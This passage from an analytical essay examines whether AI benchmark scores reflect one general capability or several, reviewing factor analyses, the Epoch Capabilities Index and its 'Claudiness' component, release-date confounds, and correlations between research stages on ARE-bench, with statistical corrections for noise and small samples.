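On the transformed scores, the ordinary factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.984 and the structured model 0.978, both well above the usual standard. The structured model did better on two measures of fit that penalise complexity. Its three main factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated any longer. Kearns concluded that size had produced the illusion of a general factor.

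His own results undermine this conclusion. When he fitted an ordinary factor model to the same transformed scores, without any information about size, he got almost the same split, with the three main factors explaining 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests the dominant factor broke up because he transformed the scores, not because he added size. Whether one factor dominates can therefore depend on how the analyst scales the scores. Size still accounted for 38% to 55% of the variation in each of the structured model's three main factors.

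Kearns also compared how well the approaches predicted a missing task. He removed each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a line to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task and predicted the top 20%. The errors below are on the transformed scale, so they are not percentages.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error on the top 20% | Tasks with a lower error than size alone |
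|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 | 19 of 19 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 19 of 19 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 | |

The structured model had a lower error than the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference between their average errors. Kearns found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). His test treated the two lists of errors as unrelated samples, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Pairing the errors by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

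Both methods outperform size alone by much more than they differ from each other. Scores on other tasks contain a lot of information that parameter count doesn't, at least when all the tasks are multiple-choice questions from the same collection. So the shared dimensions probably aren't just a proxy for size, even though they correlate with it.

*Sloth* (2024), a method by Polo and colleagues, predicts a model's unobserved skills from its parameter count and the amount of data used to train it, then predicts benchmark scores from those skills. It can therefore predict the scores of a model that nobody has trained yet, whereas Ruan and colleagues need a model's benchmark scores before they can predict its performance on another task. *Sloth* fits its curves to many benchmarks and model families at once, while allowing for differences between families. Polo and colleagues also use the skills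 to predict performance on more complex tasks involving coding and emotional intelligence.

### Has anyone predicted a research task this way?

Nobody appears to have used observational scaling laws to predict scores for ideation or analysis. The closest study is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which covers implementation. It evaluated 17 models on SWE-bench (real software problems) and Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), and used published results from RE-Bench, which tests agents on machine learning research engineering.

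The study compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure, either the first principal component or a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and then used that measure to predict the score. The best method used release date to predict the first component, and the equivalent method using the Arena rating was close behind. This suggests that a general measure is useful for forecasting agent performance. But a single component can't show whether research engineering needs a different mix of abilities from other agent work, and RE-Bench provides little evidence about whether a model has good ideas.

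Missing scores make the observational method harder to apply. The benchmark matrices that Ruan and colleagues released have fewer than 5% of their entries missing, and at least ten models have a score on every benchmark used for fitting. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a matrix with 76.7% of its entries missing. Applying the observational method there required either restricting the inputs to the eight benchmarks with the most scores or estimating all the missing entries. Even then, a model's scores on benchmarks outside the chosen block did not directly affect its prediction. Any research benchmark that only a few developers have run would have the same problem.

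The number of models needed is more manageable. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave curves nearly as accurate as all 47 they used for fitting. The 12 had to cover a wide range of strengths and include some with unusual profiles, such as models specialised in programming. Even 20 models picked at random gave much worse predictions. A researcher could therefore test ideation and analysis with a dozen or so varied models, if they all had scores on the same ordinary benchmarks. If the components predicted implementation well but consistently mispredicted ideation, that would be evidence that ideation is a separate ability. The researcher would again need at least two ideation benchmarks, to check that models scoring above or below prediction on one did the same on the other.

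## Epoch AI's benchmark collection: one large dimension and a small second one

Ruan and colleagues used eight benchmarks as inputs, and nearly every model in their table had scores on them. Current models rarely share a set of benchmarks like this. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once models get nearly full marks on it, and new ones replace it, so two models released a few years apart may have none in common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects scores from dozens of benchmarks and has developed a way to compare models despite the missing scores.

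The collection covers exam questions, long agent tasks, video and research-level mathematics, so it is broader than most of the test sets in the earlier factor analyses. But it has no category for ideation or analysis, so it bears on research skill only indirectly, by showing how many dimensions a broad set of tests has.

### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

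expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

For example, WeirdML tests coding on unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, so the expected scores are σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.

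Epoch estimates all these numbers together, looking for values that make the actual scores likely. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks, because their scores show which one is harder. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, there are 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, and the calculation doesn't use its size, developer or release date.

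The formula assumes that each model has one capability, so the index can't show that there is only one. The method can show how large the errors are under that assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and acknowledged that a single number doesn't fully describe a model. They chose a single number because it was the simplest version to try.

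The data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A single capability number for each model explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because each score was also used to estimate the model's capability. Models had only seven scores on average, so each score had a large effect on that estimate.

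Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time people need for it. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The index was therefore a better guide to performance on long tasks than most single benchmarks, although it would agree with time horizons to some extent just because both rise over time.

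The result depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count its questions twice, and they think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Two general indices can therefore give different results for the same models. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index.

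### The second component and its nickname

To look for other dimensions, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The analysis includes only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, it uses the best result. Many scores are still missing, so it fills each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores.

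The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive, as expected when tests correlate positively, and fairly even, with 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.26 for WeirdML and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The component's size is more informative than its weights. When dozens of benchmarks are equally correlated, the first component's share of the variance is close to their correlation, so a share of one half corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5, much lower than the 0.84 in Ilić's exam-heavy battery.

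The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the remaining components looked like noise. These are the largest weights on the second component.

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | -0.35 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
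| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball will land | -0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | -0.26 |

Models that score high on this component are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch nicknamed the component "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

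The squared weights add up to 1, so each one is that benchmark's share of the total. The four agentic benchmarks in the table account for 55%, the two visual ones for 20%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 for only 7%. The claim about mathematics therefore has much less support than the claim about agentic tasks.

Principal components must be uncorrelated, and the weights on the first are all positive, so every later component must have both positive and negative weights. The mixed signs are therefore not evidence of a trade-off. A Claude model with a high score on this component is worse at vision than its general level would suggest, but it may still be better at vision than most other models.

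The filled-in scores are another reason for caution. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so filling a gap can copy a pattern from one Claude model to another and make it look better supported. Giving every missing entry the average score instead makes benchmarks of the same age look alike whatever they test, because they tend to lack scores for the same models. The random tables in the parallel analysis are a fair comparison only if they have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

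Other evidence doesn't depend on filling gaps in the data. Ho and colleagues looked at where predictions based on the single capability number were furthest off. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

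Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations, including recent ones, scored higher on software engineering than on the general index. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index. Noise in the 2025 data wouldn't explain a software advantage in models released afterwards, so at least that part of Claudiness is probably real.

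Epoch calculates these indices by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimating a model's capability from its scores in one domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this requires at least two benchmarks in the domain. One could build an ideation index the same way. However, like the general index, every domain index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so they all rise at the same overall pace. They can show that one model is relatively good at software, but not that AI systems in general are improving faster at software than at mathematics.

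### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

A simpler analysis compares two benchmarks at a time, using only models with scores on both, so it doesn't need to fill in missing scores. Epoch AI did this for a subset of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations because scores level off as models approach the maximum. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73.

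Epoch then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch's write-up reverses these figures, but its summary and Epoch's newsletter both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category. The newsletter and the method description give the number of benchmarks as 15, but the summary gives it as 17.

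Suppose that a general factor affects every benchmark equally, that each category also has its own factor, and that these factors are uncorrelated. Benchmarks in different categories then correlate only through the general factor, which must account for 68% of each benchmark's variance. The category factors account for another 11%, the difference between 0.79 and 0.68, and the remaining 21% is noise and whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians of rank correlations. It also probably understates the category factors, since benchmarks labelled "other" need not have much in common. Still, if ideation, implementation and analysis were related in the same way as mathematics and coding, separate scores for them would add only a little information to a total score.

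The correlations also depend on which benchmarks qualified. With an average correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, the first component would explain at least 75% of the variance, but it explained about half in the component analysis. The filter probably accounts for part of the gap, because only widely used benchmarks share five models with every other benchmark in the group. Niche tests of video or computer use, which had the largest weights on Claudiness, are less likely to qualify.

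Individual correlations are unreliable because a pair of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. A median over more than a hundred pairs is much more stable, but it can't correct for a bias that affects every pair.

### Release date as a common cause

Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch's time horizon scores run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so any other benchmark that covers so many years will correlate strongly with them. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests. So neither the strong correlations nor the weaker ones are much evidence of whether the benchmarks measure the same skill.

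Release date can be treated statistically as a common cause of scores because it is a proxy for computing power, data and training methods, which improve over time. If two sets of scores both depend on date, the part of their correlation that comes from date is the product of each set's correlation with date.

Krakauer's data show how much correlation between benchmarks can come from release date alone. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to models' scores by release date. Date explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K and 72% in GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Taking square roots gives correlations with date of 0.69 and 0.85. Multiplying these shows that the two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.58 even if models' deviations from the trend on one were unrelated to their deviations on the other.

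Krakauer then removed the trend and correlated what was left. All ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, from 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still supported it. So models that are good for their age on one benchmark tend to be good for their age on others.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a similar drop. In a three-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and for 59.6% after the study adjusted every benchmark for release date. The size of the drop depended on how the study counted models. It was 14.9 points when configurations of the same base model counted separately, which fell short of the threshold the study had set in advance, and 24.1 points when each base model counted once, which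 passed it.

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a measure of capability built from many benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models and a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models. The paper notes that almost any competent measure would pass such checks. It does not settle whether capability has one dimension or several, because too many of the remaining correlations were missing to run a factor analysis.

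Adjusting for date can also remove too much. If better training methods raise a single general ability, that ability will rise with date, and removing the trend will remove some of the evidence for it. The raw correlations show whether models from different years rank alike across skills. Someone deciding which current model to use for research needs the adjusted correlations, which show whether models from the same period rank alike.

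### Did the first component weaken?

Krakauer also asked whether the general component has become weaker as developers took different approaches. His full table covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of its entries are filled. To get complete tables, he used four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), or those four plus GPQA Diamond, and divided the models into periods.

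| Period | First component, four tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

Krakauer concludes that the general component explained more of the variance while all developers were making larger models in much the same way, then less as they specialised in reasoning, coding and tool use. The top and bottom rows are weak evidence because they cover so few models. With three models there can be only two components, so the first must explain at least 50% of the variance whatever the scores are. With four models, it must explain at least a third.

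The main evidence is therefore the drop between the two middle periods. Krakauer argues that release date can't explain it, because models within a period are only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so the earlier models had more time to spread out in overall strength, which raises correlations. The average score on the five tests also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, differences between models shrink and noise accounts for more of the remaining variation. Either effect could weaken the first component without any model becoming more specialised.

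Samples of seven or eight models are also too small to measure the drop in the average correlation on the four tests, from 0.90 in the earlier period to 0.73 in the later one. For a single pair of benchmarks, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.90 with eight models, and about zero to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.73 with seven. Averaging six pairs helps only a little, because all six use the same models.

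When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept the old ones, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance on the four tests, again because of the wide range of release dates. No second component passed parallel analysis in any period where he could run it, and the last period had too few models.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining correlations averaged -0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. However, when five tests have nearly equal weights on the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so their correlations will average about -0.25 for any set of models. The average is therefore no evidence of trade-offs. Some pairs stayed positive, such as MATH with GPQA Diamond at 0.59 and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53. This may be meaningful, but it comes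 from only 19 models.

The first component is weaker among models of similar age than in a table covering many years, but Krakauer's data are too limited to show that it has weakened over time.

### Four axes instead of one

In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index from one ability to four. Their version also includes people as test-takers, from average members of the public to committees of experts. People find puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and graduate science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale can't represent both patterns.

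Each benchmark has four positive loadings, one for each ability. Its expected score depends on the sum of the abilities weighted by these loadings, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath |
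| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

Only 6% of the table had scores, and the average test-taker had about six. With so little data, repeated runs of the same model produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required certain groups of people to be at least as good as others on every ability, for example that experts match or beat skilled non-experts. The runs produced a single set of axes only after the researchers also added an expectation that each new release in an AI model family improves on the last, with larger gains over longer gaps. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

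The researchers compared versions by how much probability each gave to a benchmark score when that score was left out. On a logarithmic scale, the version with four axes scored about 1,000 higher than the version with one, with a standard error of 33, and 191 higher than the version with three. Adding the assumptions to the four-axis model improved it by only 107, so nearly all of the gain over one axis came from the extra axes. The data quite clearly favour several dimensions, but they don't determine which ones, since different sets of axes fitted almost equally well.

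It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from differences between AI models, because a single scale is bound to predict the human scores badly. The researchers also treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. A left-out score is easy to predict when the table still contains the same model's score at another setting, and a version with more axes can make better use of such near-copies.

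Release date may also have created the older question answering axis. The benchmarks that best define it have no scores for any model released after mid-2024, so the axis could partly reflect when people stopped using those tests. Recent models' scores on this axis come from the assumption that new releases improve on earlier ones.

The researchers also tried a model in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but it did not converge. That requirement matters for research, where a good idea can't fully compensate for code that doesn't run. An additive model, in which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, may suit exam scores better than scores for a whole research project. The data are too sparse to show which model is right.

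### Two explanations for the large dimension

Epoch's post on Claudiness gives two possible reasons why a single dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities.

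Epoch finds precedents for both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of web text, but still beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Scores alone can't show whether models have one general ability or several separate skills that developers improve together, just as they could not settle Thomson's dispute with Spearman. Suppose that each unit of effort spent on a skill raises that skill by one point and doesn't affect the others. Three developers have 30, 60 and 90 units and divide them equally between coding, mathematics and vision, so their models score 10, 20 and 30 on every skill. Three models with a single general ability of 10, 20 and 30 would produce the same table, with every correlation equal to 1.

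Now suppose the third developer moves five units from vision to coding. Its model scores 35 on coding, 25 on vision and 30 on mathematics, and a small second component appears. Epoch interprets Claudiness the same way. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models did not become exceptional at it. Epoch counts this as only a little evidence for the contingent world, because most of the variation still lies along the first component, and a deep world could produce a similar pattern if benchmarks also contain quirks that some developers prepare for.

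Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, to be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to spend this way if improving one ability improved everything. But the spending doesn't rule out that practice in one industry also helps in others. Training a model on one skill and measuring the rest is a more direct test, since it would produce different results in the two worlds.

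The answer also affects forecasts. In a deep world, progress on today's benchmarks would carry over to skills that nobody has worked on. In a contingent world, capabilities can keep rising across the board only while developers have the money and data to work on each one. A model's ideation would then keep pace with its implementation only if its developer invested in both, and correlations from past models could not guarantee that the two would rise together in future ones.

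Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, then checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make separate abilities look more common than they are. A benchmark of research ideas would have the same two problems, and a high correlation with the ECI would be convincing only if the models were released around the same time.

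## The seven research stages of ARE-bench, scored on the same seven models

Epoch AI's collection has no separate scores for the parts of research, but *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) does. It divides research work into seven stages and scores the same seven models on each, which gives a small score matrix with no gaps.

### How the benchmark scores a stage

The 75 tasks come from researchers who used AI agents in their own projects and supplied the recorded sessions and files. Each task starts with a request that a researcher made partway through a project, such as to repair a failed experiment or add a table to a paper. The agent receives the request, a summary of the earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they stood at that moment, including outdated versions and failed attempts. The language model GLM-5.3 then judges the work against a checklist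 that the agent never sees. The checklists contain 1,173 yes-or-no items in total, and each item belongs to one of the seven stages.

| Stage | Examples of what the items check | Tasks | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Finding and checking literature, defining the research question | 26 | 111 |
| Design | Planning controls, repeated experiments and metrics | 41 | 268 |
| Data and environment | Installing software, preparing data | 20 | 45 |
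| Code | Writing, changing and testing algorithms | 32 | 217 |
| Execution | Running experiments, diagnosing and repairing failures | 33 | 173 |
| Analysis | Computing statistics, comparing and interpreting results | 34 | 92 |
| Writing | Drafting and revising papers, answering reviewers | 31 | 267 |

The task counts add up to 217 because a typical task has items from about three stages. In one task, for example, the agent has to repair the training of a model that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene. The task's 20 items cover the method's code, the training run, the validation records and the final report. The agent got training running again in two attempts. One passed all 20 items, but the other passed only 16 because its code departed from the method in the paper that the researcher wanted to reproduce.

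A task passes a stage only if all its items in that stage pass. The models passed between 80% and 93% of the items on an average task, but they fully completed only 26% to 66% of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed each stage, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Survey | Design | Data and environment | Code | Execution | Analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
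| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88.5 | 73.2 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.5 | 62.6 | 95.0 | 71.9 | 61.6 | 76.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.2 | 58.5 | 83.3 | 67.7 | 50.5 | 60.8 | 67.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 76.9 | 56.9 | 85.0 | 63.5 | 59.6 | 71.6 | 58.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 86.7 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 64.7 | 47.3 |
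| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.4 | 40.7 | 80.0 | 59.4 | 39.4 | 58.8 | 51.6 |

The data and environment, code, and execution stages together correspond to implementation, and the analysis stage to analysis. Ideation has no stage of its own. The agent proposes research questions and hypotheses in the survey stage and plans experiments in the design stage, but only after the researcher has chosen the project's direction.

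### Do the models have different strengths?

GPT-6.1-Sol leads five of the seven ARE-bench stages, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads design and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads the data and environment stage. Kimi-K3 is third on code and last on writing, while Qwen3.8-Max is fourth overall and second on writing. Lin and colleagues argue that a single score can't capture this pattern, and that a benchmark covering only one stage would rank the models differently.

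Several of these rankings depend on a few attempts. Each model made 96 attempts at code, three at each of 32 tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 71 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 69, so third place was decided by two attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 leads design by four attempts out of 123, and Qwen3.8-Max leads Claude Opus 5.5 on writing by three out of 93.

Agents also get different results when they repeat the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs, with a median of 1.5. It calculated that, at the median, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each. On ARE-bench's code stage, the typical standard deviation between runs is 6.3 points, partly because the stage has so few tasks. By the same calculation, confirming a gap as small as the one between Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take about 145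 runs of each model.

The contrast between Kimi-K3's own scores is more reliable. Kimi-K3 scores 2.7 points above the seven-model average on code and 14.6 points below it on writing, a difference of 17.3 points. Noise between runs would typically shift that difference by about 5 points, so Kimi-K3 is probably worse at these writing tasks than its coding would suggest. But one model can have an uneven profile even if models that do well at one stage strongly tend to do well at the others, so the correlations are needed too.

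### The correlations between stages

Lin and colleagues compare the models' ranks but don't correlate the stages. The correlations below, and the figures derived from them, are new calculations from the published scores.

| | Survey | Design | Data and environment | Code | Execution | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.97 | | | | | |
| Data and environment | 0.53 | 0.47 | | | | |
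| Code | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.58 | | | |
| Execution | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.80 | | |
| Analysis | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.97 | |
| Writing | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

All 21 correlations between stages are positive, with an average of 0.75. Even code and writing, on which Kimi-K3's scores look so uneven, correlate at 0.65. The first principal component explains 80% of the variance, just above the 79% minimum given by the formula for equal correlations. Execution and survey have the highest loadings on this component, at 0.98 and 0.97, and the data and environment stage has the lowest, at 0.66.

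The second component explains 10% of the variance and mainly contrasts data and environment with writing. Its eigenvalue is only 0.7, whereas random scores for seven models on seven stages usually produce a second eigenvalue well above 1, so parallel analysis would keep only the first component. This is weak evidence against a second ability, because the first component leaves a total eigenvalue of only 1.4 for all the others, and a real but modest second ability would be unlikely to pass the test.

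The three implementation stages don't form their own cluster. On average, they correlate at 0.66 with one another and 0.76 with survey, design and analysis. Execution correlates at 0.80 with code but at 0.97 with analysis and 0.95 with survey.

Execution and analysis may correlate so highly (0.97) partly because of how Lin and colleagues defined the stages. Their execution stage includes describing training trends, comparing the effects of experiment settings and working out why a method failed, all of which another researcher might have called analysis. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for a single research ability than it would be if the two stages tested clearly different skills.

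### Estimating the noise from repeated runs

The data and environment stage has the lowest correlations in the table, which could mean that it needs a different skill or that its scores are noisier. Lin and colleagues report how much each model's score varied across the three runs, which helps to distinguish these explanations.

Averaging three runs divides the variance of the noise by three. The reliability of a stage's scores is then

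reliability = 1 − (variance between runs / 3) / (variance between the models' averages)

For code, the variance between runs averages 40.0 across the seven models, and a third of that is 13.3. The variance between the seven models' scores is 75.9, so the reliability is 1 − 13.3 / 75.9, or 0.82. About 18% of the variance between models' code scores is noise.

| Stage | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation between models | Reliability |
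|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.0 | 7.9 | 0.86 |
| Design | 4.6 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Data and environment | 6.5 | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| Code | 6.3 | 8.7 | 0.82 |
| Execution | 4.1 | 12.6 | 0.97 |
| Analysis | 3.7 | 10.2 | 0.96 |
| Writing | 6.4 | 11.0 | 0.89 |

Most of these values are similar to those of other agent benchmarks. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents compete in a simulated marketplace, reliability was 0.89 when scores were averaged over five runs and 0.94 over ten. The data and environment stage is the exception. All seven models pass between 80% and 95% of its 20 tasks, so the differences between them are small, and a single task changes a run's score by five points. With that much noise, it would take about 39 runs of each model to reach a reliability of 0.9.

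Even the high reliability values are probably too optimistic, because all three runs use the same tasks. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) explains that, in tests for people, a reliability computed on a fixed set of questions describes how precisely those questions rank people, and can leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The writing stage has 31 tasks. If a model passes about 60% of such tasks, its score would vary by up to 9 points from one set of 31 to another. In the worst case, if that variation were unrelated between models, the reliability of the writing scores would be about 0.4 instead of 0.89. The models all attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every score and much of the variation cancels out, but the published scores don't show how much.

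### Correcting the correlations for noise

Spearman proposed a correction for noise in 1904. It divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

The corrected correlation between code and writing is 0.65 / √(0.82 × 0.89), or 0.76. For data and environment with writing, it is 0.39 / √(0.41 × 0.89), or 0.65. The correction raises the average of all 21 correlations from 0.75 to 0.91. It also makes the average correlation among the three implementation stages (0.95) almost the same as the average between them and survey, design and analysis (0.94). The low correlations of data and environment could therefore be mostly due to noise.

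Five of the 21 corrected correlations are greater than 1, which is impossible, so these numbers are weaker evidence for a single ability than they look. For example, the corrected correlation is 1.07 between survey and design, and 1.06 between the data and environment stage and analysis. The formula is unreliable with so few models because it divides by reliabilities that are themselves rough estimates.

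Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found the same problem when they correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn. They did this separately for 100 classes of images, and Spearman's formula gave a correlation above 1 or below -1 in 70 of them. They also proved that the formula's expected squared error is infinite, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. This happens because an estimated reliability can be very close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous result.

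They propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly greater than zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's plausible range, which makes the correction smaller. A unit in their simulations plays the same role as a model here, where there are seven. With 500 units, the method more than halved the error. With 20 units and low reliability, it made no correction 94% of the time.

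The data and environment stage fails this test, which divides the variance between models, multiplied by the number of runs, by the variance between runs. Its ratio is 1.7, below the roughly 2.2 needed to pass at the 10% significance level that Li and Ni use. Its six correlations should therefore stay uncorrected, and its corrected correlation of 0.65 with writing means little. Code and writing both pass, and the cautious version of the correction raises the correlation between them from 0.65 to at most 0.68, compared with 0.76 from Spearman's formula.

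The correction also assumes that the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other, which is doubtful here because a single run of a task usually contributes to the scores for several stages. If the agent misunderstands the request, it may fail items in design, code and writing together. Li and Ni found that the errors of their two measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15.

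Shared noise of this kind could explain some of the impossible values above. Li and Ni avoid it by taking the two scores from different runs. For ARE-bench, that would mean correlating the models' code scores from one run with their writing scores from another. The published tables give only averages and standard deviations, but Lin and colleagues say their data release includes a record for every task and run, which could be used for this calculation.

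### What seven models can show

Noise in the scores is a smaller problem than the number of models. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, in 95% of repeated studies, it would contain the true value. Correlations near 1 have lopsided ranges, so the usual method first converts r to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the Fisher z scale, the standard error is 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With seven models it is 1 / √4, or 0.5. For code and writing, r is 0.65 and z is 0.77. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from -0.21 to 1.75, which converts back to correlations from about -0.2 to 0.94. The data are therefore compatible with code and writing being unrelated skills or almost the same skill.

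| Pair | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and design | 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.996 |
| Execution and analysis | 0.97 | 0.81 to 0.996 |
| Code and writing | 0.65 | -0.2 to 0.94 |
| Data and environment, and writing | 0.39 | -0.5 to 0.88 |

Eight of the 21 intervals include zero. These are the intervals for all six pairs that include the data and environment stage, plus code with writing and analysis with writing. It would take around 125 models to narrow the interval for a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.1 on either side. *One Capability or Many?* came close to that number by keeping only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark in its set. This held the standard error of each correlation below about 0.1.

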